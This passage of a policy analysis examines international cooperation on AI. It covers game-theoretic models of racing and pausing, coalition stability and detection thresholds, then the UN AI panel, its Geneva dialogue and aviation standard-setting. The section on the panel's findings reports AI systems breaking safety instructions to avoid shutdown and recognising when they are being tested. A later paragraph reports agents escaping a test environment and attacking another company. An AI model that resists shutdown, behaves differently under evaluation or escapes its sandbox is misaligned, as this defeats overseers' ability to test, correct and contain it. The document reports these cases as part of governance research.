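In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods, which are benefits that reach every country whether or not it helped provide them. He covers several of the examples below in a 2007 Carnegie Council talk of the same name.

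- Single best effort: one state or a small group can do the job for everyone, such as deflecting an asteroid.
- Weakest link: the result depends on the state that does least. Polio can spread again from any country that has not eliminated it.
- Aggregate effort: the result depends on the total of all contributions, as with cutting greenhouse gas emissions.
- Mutual restraint: states agree on what they ought not to do, such as testing nuclear weapons.

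Another chapter covers coordination, where states agree on what they ought to do, such as keeping international time. The table applies the four questions to the seven AI tasks and gives the closest type for each.

| Task | Who must take part | Gain from cheating | Visible in time? | Does one failure undo the rest? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Enough experts, with access to data | Small | Usually | No | Single best effort |
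| Setting standards | The main producers and markets | Small, if compliance is cheap | Usually | No | Coordination |
| Reporting incidents | States where developers work | Moderate: a state avoids embarrassment | Often not | Sometimes | Aggregate effort |
| Inspecting | Every state under the agreement | Large, if there is something to hide | Depends on the methods | Yes, if one site stays hidden | Weakest link |
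| Limiting | Every state able to exceed the limit | Large | Only with inspection | Yes, if one system can cause catastrophe | Mutual restraint (disputed) |
| Enforcing | States with leverage over the offender | Moderate: others bear the cost | Often | Yes, if a major supplier refuses | Aggregate effort |
| Developing or sharing jointly | A few states with money and compute | Small for research, larger for access | Varies | Yes, if a recipient leaks the system | Single best effort |

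The type of cooperation a task requires can depend on its details. Agreeing on a common test method is a coordination problem, but a standard that makes companies delay a release gives an advantage to whoever ignores it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic scenarios, classes standard-setting as coordination and capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. It treats the adoption of safe practices as a third type, in which each side is willing to adopt them if it expects the other to do so.

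Enforcement through broad trade sanctions needs many states to take part, and each would rather leave it to the others because joining means losing business. Cutting off advanced chips might take only one or two governments with control over the supply chain, which would make enforcement closer to a single-best-effort task. Joint development is also a best-effort task while the work stays in one laboratory, but sharing the finished system creates a weakest-link problem, because everyone's security then depends on the most careless recipient.

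Wide membership can still be valuable where the procedure does not strictly require it, as in assessing evidence, because of the legitimacy it brings.

### Is a pause a matter of restraint or assurance?

People disagree most about how to classify a pause in superintelligence development, because they dispute whether a state would gain by racing while its rival held back.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a rivalry coefficient. A state that pauses alone loses security by this measure, so both sides cut safety to the minimum. The paper justifies the measure by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while loss of control over AI is a future one. But the formula leaves out the main reason either state might have to pause, because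 it has no term for a catastrophe that would harm both.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that because the race endangers everyone, it is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or assurance game. Each state would rather pause if the other pauses, but race if the other races. The game has two equilibria, mutual pause and mutual race, and the problem is to reach the better one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that either description can be right, depending mainly on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers rather than past cases.

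A much simpler calculation than theirs, with two equal states, shows how the answer changes. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely later, worth 0.5. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both race, each adds its own 15% risk of catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 28%.

| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
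|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.08 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.75 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

In this version, if one state pauses, its rival does better to pause too once a catastrophe is about 2.3 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 2.8, a state would pause even if its rival raced. This second threshold depends on the assumption that a second racer adds risk. Without that added risk, a state would never pause while its rival raced, however bad the catastrophe, and every case above 2.3 would be an assurance problem.

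Roussel and colleagues think that governments are moving toward the cautious end. They cite open letters from scientists and polls in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Both are weak evidence about governments, which may weigh the risks differently from voters. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

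We also cannot tell from the behaviour of the United States and China whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Both allow their companies to train ever more capable models, which we would expect in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a trust dilemma if each government thought the other would race.

In a trust dilemma, an institution mainly has to show each side that the other is pausing. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also has to remove the incentive to cheat, and *The Manhattan Trap* doubts that any realistic commitment could do that when a state believes its survival is at stake. Both views imply a need for verification, but they differ on whether it would be enough.

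### How many states would hold back?

If a limit on AI is a prisoner's dilemma, we can ask how large an agreement could become without an outside enforcer. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) answers this by looking for a self-enforcing agreement, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In the simplest version of his model, each state that holds back pays a cost *c* and gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b*. Because *b* is smaller than *c*, no state would hold back alone. If *k* states hold back, each of them gets *kb* − *c*, while each outsider gets *kb* and pays nothing. The members decide together what to do, and they will hold back only if they gain from it, which requires *k* to be greater than *c/b*. The stable group is therefore the smallest whole number at or above *c/b*. (If *c/b* is itself a whole number, a group of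 that size only breaks even, and Barrett takes the next number up.)

For example, if *c* is 2.5 and *b* is 1, then *c/b* is 2.5 and the stable group has three members:

| Members | What the members do | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Go ahead, since holding back would give each −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Hold back | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | Hold back | 1.5 | 4 |

If one of the three states leaves, the remaining two no longer find it worthwhile to hold back, so the leaver's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0. If a fourth state joins, its payoff drops from 3 to 1.5. No state therefore gains by joining or leaving. A group of four would lose a member, because the state that left would raise its payoff from 1.5 to 3 while the other three kept holding back.

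This calculation doesn't depend on the number of states, so the stable group has three members whether there are three states or 193. With 193 states, the pact produces less than 2% of the total benefit of full cooperation. Each state would get 190.5 if all held back, but under the pact the three members get 0.5 each and the other 190 states get 3 each.

In the model, large agreements are possible only where they achieve little. If each state had to give up 192.5 to hold back, all 193 would join, because if any one left, the rest would no longer benefit from restraint. But each state would gain only 0.5 from the agreement. Barrett concludes that states can sustain the least cooperation where they need it most.

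He reaches the same limit when the game repeats and members can punish a cheat. Suppose one of three members cheats, then makes amends by holding back alone for a period. The other two each get 1 during that period, more than the 0.5 they would get by restoring the agreement at once, so they carry out the punishment. In a group of four, the other three would each get 1 from punishing and 1.5 from forgiving, so they would forgive, and a member considering cheating would expect them to.

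Real treaties are often bigger than this. The average environmental agreement has 25 members, according to Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Harstad offers one explanation for treaties that limit emissions but let each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. If one country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement while they wait for it to return. They invest little during that time, because a country with more clean technology will have to promise deeper cuts in the next round. Their low investment hurts the absent country too, which gives it a reason to join.

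States can also change the incentives by linking an agreement to something else they value. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, restricts trade with countries outside it. The figure of three therefore shows how little states can expect from an agreement whose only threat is that the members will stop cooperating, and it is not a forecast for AI.

### How likely must detection be?

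Barrett's model assumes that every state can see what the others do. If they can, a threat strong enough to deter members from leaving openly will also deter cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. But a government could train a forbidden model in secret while remaining a member.

Return to the pact between two states, in which keeping the agreement is worth 0.5 to each. Cheating was worth 1 in the earlier table. Now add a prize, since the cheat may gain a technological lead worth another 1, so that undetected cheating pays 2. If the other side detects it in time, that side goes ahead as well, and both get 0. With *p* as the probability of detection in time, the pact holds if:

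0.5 ≥ 2 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*

This gives *p* ≥ 0.75, so detection must be at least 75% likely. Without the prize, 50% would be enough. The required probability rises quickly with the value of the prize. It would be 95% if undetected cheating were worth 10, and 99% if it were worth 50.

Penalties can make up for weaker detection. If sanctions from other states left a detected cheat with −1, a 50% chance of detection would again be enough. But a 20% chance that a mistaken accusation will end the pact lowers the value of keeping it to 0.4 and raises the required chance of detection to 80%.

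The words "in time" matter because AI develops quickly. Suppose each monthly check has a 20% chance of finding a violation. If the violation takes six months to complete, inspectors have about a 74% chance of catching it, slightly less than the pact needs. If better chips or algorithms cut the work to three months, that chance falls to 49%, even though the inspectors are just as competent. These figures are optimistic because they treat each check as independent, whereas inspectors who do not know about a hidden data centre in January will probably not know about it in June.

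### What if the assumptions are wrong?

Barrett's model treats all states as equal, though he acknowledges that they are not. The formula gives the number of members an agreement needs but doesn't identify which states they should be. Three states with no frontier developers could form a pact, but it would not restrain any frontier developer. Anyone applying the model to AI therefore has to establish which states must take part before calculating how many are needed.

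Inequality also affects the incentive to cheat. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is greatest when two states are nearly level. If one is well ahead, it may pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway. The state behind may then race because it sees the pause as its only chance to catch up. An agreement with identical terms could therefore work for the leader but not for its rival.

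The model also assumes that states can reverse their choices, so that when one cheats, the others resume what they were doing and everyone is back where they started. This may not be true of AI development, because a company cannot recall an AI model once people around the world have downloaded it, and a state that has fallen a year behind may not be able to catch up. A state caught cheating would then keep most of its gain, and the payoff of 0 in the detection calculation would be too low.

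An agreement would be hardest to sustain if winning the race brought a decisive lead, meaning an advantage large enough to dominate rivals permanently. Cheating might then be so valuable that no realistic inspection system could detect it reliably enough to deter it. Researchers disagree about whether the winner would gain such an advantage. Roussel and colleagues find that the smaller the advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a pause to become stable. An agreement's prospects may therefore depend more on beliefs about a decisive lead than on how many states negotiate it.

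### Does a shared danger make cooperation easier?

If everyone knew exactly where catastrophe began, fear of crossing that threshold might be enough to make them keep an agreement. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played one of four versions of a game in groups of ten, with ten groups per version.

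Each player could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and another ten that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each player also lost a larger sum, the "catastrophe". Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the others, the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both were uncertain, and a spinning wheel determined the unknown values after the players had contributed.

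| Version | Average pledges per group | Average contributions per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold known | 147 chips | 151 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 144 chips | 156 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 158 chips | 77 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 155 chips | 80 chips | 0 of 10 |

The incentives explain most of the difference. With a known threshold, a fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine players each contributed 15, a player who gave nothing saved €6 but lost more than €15 because the group fell short. In each of the two groups that missed the threshold, a single player had contributed far less than promised.

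When the threshold was uncertain, each extra chip between 100 and 200 only reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Including the €0.05 payment, an expensive chip was worth €0.20 to the player who bought it and €2 to the whole group, but it cost €1, so the coordination game became a prisoner's dilemma. Most players contributed less than they had pledged. Only four of these 20 groups reduced the chance of catastrophe at all, and all four still suffered one when the wheel was spun.

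Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, probably because even the smallest possible loss, €10, exceeded the cost of contributing a fair share. The result might have been different if some players had expected a trivial loss, as some governments may with AI.

Communication seems to have helped when players knew the threshold. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six players had to reach a known target over ten rounds without communicating. Only half of the ten groups succeeded. This game also differed in other ways from the one that allowed communication, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a forum without enforcement power can still be useful when the task is coordination.

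The success rates are a poor guide to the odds of an AI treaty, because governments differ from the students who played the game. The students were equal, played once, risked small sums and could all see afterwards what each player had given. Governments are unequal and can hide what they do, though they also have years to learn about each other and change course, which could make cooperation easier. A player who held back chips saved only a few euros, whereas a state that cheats on an AI agreement may gain a lead over its rival. The finding that an uncertain threshold weakens cooperation is more likely to apply to governments, because it follows from the game's incentives. Those incentives could arise in many fields, and the students were not told that the game was about climate.

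AI resembles the uncertain version because nobody knows what level of capability or amount of compute would make a catastrophe likely. A treaty could limit compute, but exceeding the limit by 1% would not bring sudden disaster, so each state would still be tempted to go slightly beyond it.

Better evidence might help, though perhaps only if it greatly narrows the range of uncertainty. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation succeeded when uncertainty was small and failed when it was large, with a fairly sharp dividing line between the two. A scientific panel could therefore make progress for years before its work visibly affected negotiations. Even a vague warning may help in the meantime. According to a review of the experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention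 of dangerous climate change*, players cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

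## Assessing evidence and providing a forum

If uncertainty about where danger begins makes restraint harder, governments have a reason to pay scientists to reduce that uncertainty. Scientific assessment also requires less of states than inspections or limits do. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly forum to discuss the panel's findings, and their first year gives some evidence of what each can do.

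### The steps of an assessment

An intergovernmental assessment reviews existing research and does not produce new experiments. It usually runs through six steps:

1. Mandate: governments decide which questions the experts will answer and which they must leave alone.
2. Choice of experts: governments and scientific organisations nominate candidates, and an official or committee selects from them, balancing regions and disciplines as well as ability.
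3. Drafting: the experts read the literature, judge how strong it is and write chapters, often with a confidence level for each finding.
4. Review: outside scientists, and often governments, comment on the drafts, and the authors respond.
5. Approval: government delegates agree on the wording of a short summary. Some bodies leave this step out.
6. Use: negotiators, regulators and courts draw on the findings.

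The IPCC is the usual model. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, and almost every government has joined. Its assessment cycles take six to seven years, writes Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Each cycle produces several reports. The one on the physical science of climate change in the most recent complete cycle took almost four years from outline to publication:

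| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Governments approved the outline | September 2017 |
| The IPCC named the authors | April 2018 |
| Experts reviewed the first draft | April to June 2019 |
| Experts and governments reviewed the second draft | March to June 2020 |
| Authors stopped adding new research | January 2021 |
| Governments commented on the final draft | May to June 2021 |
| Governments approved the summary line by line | 26 July to 6 August 2021 |

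At the IPCC's approval session, government delegates go through the summary sentence by sentence. They work by consensus, so any government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, which the delegates do not edit.

This protects the science fairly well, but governments can still get material removed from the summary. At a session in Berlin in 2014, several governments objected to charts of emissions growth that grouped countries by income, because they feared the grouping would influence the coming negotiations on a climate treaty. The IPCC dropped the charts from the summary but kept them in the full report, which far fewer politicians read.

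### What government approval buys and costs

The argument for approval is that a government cannot easily dismiss a summary as foreign or partisan science after accepting every line of it, so negotiators can start from shared facts.

Governments that approve the summary of an IPCC report can still distance themselves from its findings. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of global warming, but the US delegation said at the time that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Two months later, at a climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and offered only to "note" it. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

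The obvious drawback of the IPCC's process is its slowness, which matters more for AI than for climate. An AI panel that copied the IPCC's timetable would mostly describe systems that were no longer in use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel, 2026) cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At that pace, this length would grow about 1.8- to 2.8-fold in the six months between the IPCC's cutoff for new research and the report's publication. It would grow at least a hundredfold over the 47 months from outline to publication.

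However, the approval session itself took only 12 days, and the last round of government comments began less than three months before the session ended. Drafting and review filled most of the 47 months. An AI panel could therefore keep some form of government approval and still publish every year, if it shortened everything else. Approval would restrict what the panel's summary could say more than it would delay publication. Under a consensus rule, the United States or China could each hold up a sentence about the dangers of models that its own companies build.

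Oweke warns that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, but that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments may produce findings that no policymaker uses.

### How the UN built its AI panel

During negotiations over the panel, developing countries wanted governments to give it some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, almost everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies. The resulting resolution contains no approval step. It also leaves the panel's rules of procedure open, whereas a plenary of member governments sets the IPCC's.

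More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the 40 places, according to the UN press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire). The resolution allows no more than two members of any one nationality, so the United States and China have only two each. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

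The General Assembly adopted the panel's terms without a vote in 2025, but in February 2026 it appointed the members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US delegation argued that AI governance was outside the UN's proper role. The appointments needed only a majority, so the panel went ahead without the support of the United States, whose companies it most needs to hear from.

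The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In between, its members met in person for three days and held more than 60 online meetings. They reached "broad consensus" without requiring any member to endorse every point. The panel has also begun issuing thematic briefs between annual reports. The briefs can respond to events faster, but Oweke notes that they undergo less scientific scrutiny. The panel describes wider consultation with outside experts as a later step in its report, so it saved time partly by postponing the review that takes up years of an IPCC cycle.

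The panel's independence has limits too. The secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic donor, for contributions "without whom the Panel would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". No AI company is on the list, but four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Only two members are American, so at least two of these four have other nationalities. A cap on nationality therefore does little to limit the influence of one country's industry. Within a week of the report's publication, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that it does not establish the panel's independence.

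### What the panel found

The panel describes AI as advancing faster than the means of measuring or governing it. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models now answer about 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023. On a growing number of tests, AI systems score so highly that the results no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

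The panel, whose 40 members are of nearly as many nationalities, finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and it reports growing evidence that some already violate them. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes a good safety result harder to trust. The panel warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

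It also sets out what it cannot conclude. Researchers do not know whether AI's effects on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth. Evidence on jobs is mixed. One US study found a relative fall of roughly 15% in the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the panel considers the extent of that risk poorly understood. It found over 40 types of instrument for governing AI but little evidence on whether they work.

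The last two gaps matter directly for any agreement to limit AI, because governments would want to know how dangerous a given capability is and whether a rule would contain it. After its first report, the panel can confirm that the danger is plausible but cannot say where it begins, so the threshold, in the terms of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, remains uncertain.

### Can the panel see what companies know?

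Much of the important evidence about frontier AI is held by a few companies, whereas climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without relying on oil companies. The panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Like Chatham House, it finds that governments mostly see what developers choose to share, and it warns that the companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models.

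The panel's access depends on the kind of evidence:

| Evidence | How the panel can get it |
|---|---|
| Research papers, published safety frameworks, descriptions of released models | Directly |
| Reports that developers must make to regulators | Only if the law makes them public or a government passes them on |
| Results from national institutes that test models | Only if the institute and the developer agree |
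| Internal tests, unreleased models and failures during development | Only if the company volunteers it |

The General Assembly asked the panel to synthesise existing research and gave it no power to demand anything. Its members from industry may know more than they can publish, because their employers control confidential information. Less than two weeks after the panel published its report, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The panel had described the general problem of agents that break instructions, but an assessment of published research could include this case only after the companies disclosed it.

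A panel without legal powers could still send every frontier developer the same questions and publish the answers, along with the names of those that declined. Companies that want to look responsible would have some reason to reply. But the answers would be hard to check, and the process would not reveal a failure that a company was determined to hide.

National disclosure laws could go further. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, summarises a July meeting of officials and experts. Participants suggested separating what developers should disclose to the public from what they should show only to institutions and evaluators. The UN panel would need a secure way to receive the restricted information, and its members would have to accept that they could not publish the details behind some findings.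 This arrangement would better suit governments that already trust the panel.

### The International AI Safety Report

Before the UN panel was created, the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a series of reports on the safety of general-purpose AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the next edition, appeared in February with contributions from more than 100 experts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

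| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of mandate | Member governments | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Experts | Hundreds of authors, mostly nominated by governments | More than 100, under one chair | 40, appointed by the Assembly |
| Governments' role in the text | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers | No formal role |
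| Interval | Six to seven years | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |
| Scope | Climate change | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives governments an advisory role. Advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU could point out errors and omissions, but they could not veto a finding because the experts kept full discretion over the content. This arrangement includes fewer countries than the UN's and depends heavily on the UK government, whose AI Security Institute supplies the secretariat. If the government lost interest, the report would need another secretariat.

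Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the two reports converging on the same risks, including job losses, biological threats and cyberattacks. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent reports would provide, because the reports share a leading scientist and the UN panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main claims, including that developers control what outsiders can see. The panel's contribution is clearer on subjects the Safety Report does not concentrate on, such as how badly AI serves most of the world's languages. The panel found, for example, that machine translation into Tigrinya had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis".

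### The dialogue in Geneva

The UN AI dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Published attendance figures vary, but the official summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, puts attendance at more than 3,000, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, said the meeting would show that the UN was not "lost in the past or too slow to act" (IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026)).

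More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written contributions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with the skills, data and computers that poorer countries lack) first. Most other groups put safety first. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. A government in that position may worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about a frontier model it has no means of building.

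Neither frontier state used the meeting to negotiate limits on frontier AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who stressed adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. The EU asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

China put its effort into its own organisation. Ten days after the dialogue, President Xi opened a conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. The conference called for AI capacity-building to have a prominent place in global governance (EIN Presswire's *Chair’s Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*), close to what most governments had told the UN they wanted. Some participants in the Brookings meeting dismissed the new organisation as being for show, noting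 that no Western country and few African ones had signed. China's offer could still draw developing countries away from the UN if the UN has little to give them.

The co-chairs published their summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds great promise for development but has wide-ranging effects that countries must weigh.
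- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so they need sustained investment and cooperation.
- Governments and companies must respect human rights, and protect children in particular, at every stage of AI's life cycle.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to convene them.

None of the four mentions loss of control over AI systems, dangerous capabilities or independent testing, although the panel had warned about all three less than a week earlier. The timing explains some of this, since delegations had five days to read a 58-page report and the organisers had already settled the themes. But the list also looks like what critics of consensus would predict, because hardly any government would object to anything on it. The list is not binding. It records the impressions of two ambassadors, who also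 noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of the questions a coordinating institution would have to answer.

The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task is harder because, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. So far the General Assembly has not authorised any session of the dialogue after May, while the panel's members serve until 2029.

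The co-chairs could simply describe disagreements in Geneva, but the word "agree" means they must seek governments' support for a text in New York. A single determined delegation may be able to weaken that text, and the co-chairs will have to choose between a vague statement that every government accepts and a more useful one that some reject.

### What assessment and discussion can change

The panel can be most useful to governments that lack the expertise to assess frontier models, which it reports is true of most countries, including many rich ones. These governments now have a free summary of the evidence from scientists who do not work for the US government, the Chinese government or company lobbyists. Without needing the frontier states' agreement, they can use it to write better laws, ask companies sharper questions and judge whether a proposed treaty would address a real danger.

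The effect on the frontier states themselves is likely to be smaller. The United States and China have better information about AI than the panel does, and a shared description of a risk does not remove the advantage of going ahead while a rival holds back. In climate policy, the IPCC's first report in 1990 helped lead to the UN climate convention two years later, and most governments now accept that human activity is warming the planet. Yet the world emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels each year than it did in 1990.

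The dialogue can give officials from rival countries a regular reason to meet, and it gives small states their only guaranteed seat. Several participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. Those two governments made a bilateral agreement in September to discuss AI risks.

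Observers can check for failure by looking at when the panel's next annual report arrives and how old its evidence is. The report should reach delegations well before 3 May, since arriving in the last week of April would repeat the timing problem in Geneva. At the doubling times the panel cites, year-old evidence describes systems that could manage tasks only an eighth to a third as long as current systems can.

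Dilution is harder to spot, because readers rarely see what the panel cut from its drafts. They can, however, compare editions. If the panel stopped warning that nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions, it should be able to cite new research that justifies the change. Readers can also compare the panel's work with the Safety Report, which covers much of the same evidence but does not have to satisfy the General Assembly. The first briefs that the panel named as examples concern the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. All three topics are important, but if the series never covered loss of control or dangerous capabilities, that would suggest that the panel was avoiding its most contentious subjects.

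Finally, the frontier states may ignore the work, though the Safety Report offers some encouragement. Participants in the Brookings meeting said that California had drawn on it for a law requiring developers to report serious risks, and that its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, lawmakers in both frontier states have used an assessment that no government had to approve. The UN panel began publishing less than five months ago, too recently to expect the same influence, but US and Chinese officials will have an early chance to use its findings on unreliable safety tests when they exchange practices for testing models before release.

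## Setting technical standards and test methods

Governments set technical standards together long before the UN existed. In the early 1850s a telegram often had to stop at a European border, where a clerk wrote it out by hand and passed it to a colleague on the other side to send again. Twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris in 1865 and agreed on a common code and shared rules for handling messages. The union is now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that almost every state has joined.

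Nobody had to police the telegraph code, because an office that switched to another code could no longer exchange messages with its neighbours. Abandoning a shared standard mostly hurts whoever abandons it. But this incentive does not prevent every violation. States have jammed foreign radio broadcasts for decades despite ITU rules, because a government that jams another country's station can still use its own.

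### How an aviation standard becomes national law

Aviation is a closer parallel to AI, because many of its standards exist to keep people safe. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states and maintains more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on subjects ranging from pilots' licences to runways. ICAO says a new one typically takes about two years from proposal to adoption. The table shows the steps for a hypothetical standard that enters the process in March 2024.

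| Stage | What happens | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal and drafting | An expert panel drafts the standard, and ICAO's Air Navigation Commission reviews it and asks member states for comments | March 2024 to early 2026 |
| Adoption | ICAO's Council of 36 states adopts it by a two-thirds vote | March 2026 |
| Disapproval | States have three months to object | Until about July 2026 |
| Effective date | The standard becomes effective unless a majority of members have objected | July 2026 |
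| Differences | States tell ICAO where their own rules will differ | October 2026 |
| Application | States must apply the standard | November 2026 |

The whole process takes about 32 months but can take much longer. After Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, the Council took two years to adopt a rule that new airliners in distress must transmit their position at least once a minute. The rule was due to apply from 2021, but ICAO postponed it until 2025. According to a working paper for ICAO's Assembly, states and industry had been unable to meet several such dates.

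No single state can block an ICAO standard. The Council needs 24 of its 36 votes to adopt one, and 97 members would then have to object to overturn it. According to Imibo's *ICAO Amendment Process*, an unofficial guide, this has never happened. A state that cannot or will not comply can opt out by filing a difference, which ICAO reports to the other members. The least willing state therefore can't set the terms for everyone, as it could under a consensus rule.

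Even then, the standard applies to an airline only through national law. A third of ICAO's members struggle to set up procedures for updating their aviation laws and regulations on time, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024.

### Safety audits and landing rights

Since 1999, ICAO has audited how well its member governments supervise aviation. It leaves auditing the airlines to those governments. Auditors work from a standard list of questions (790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024), and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors.

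Among the 159 states for which ICAO compared results, the average score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. It reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*. The results vary widely by type of task:

| Part of a state's oversight | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% |
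| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

States do best at passing laws and worst at acting on the problems they find. When ICAO repeated an audit, the state's score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, but fell in 39, by an average of 15.

Audits are also rare. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the audit programme's newsletter, lists only 20 audit activities for 2025, along with seven postponements. At that rate, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once. The official who oversees the programme sees a need to explore time limits on old audit results.

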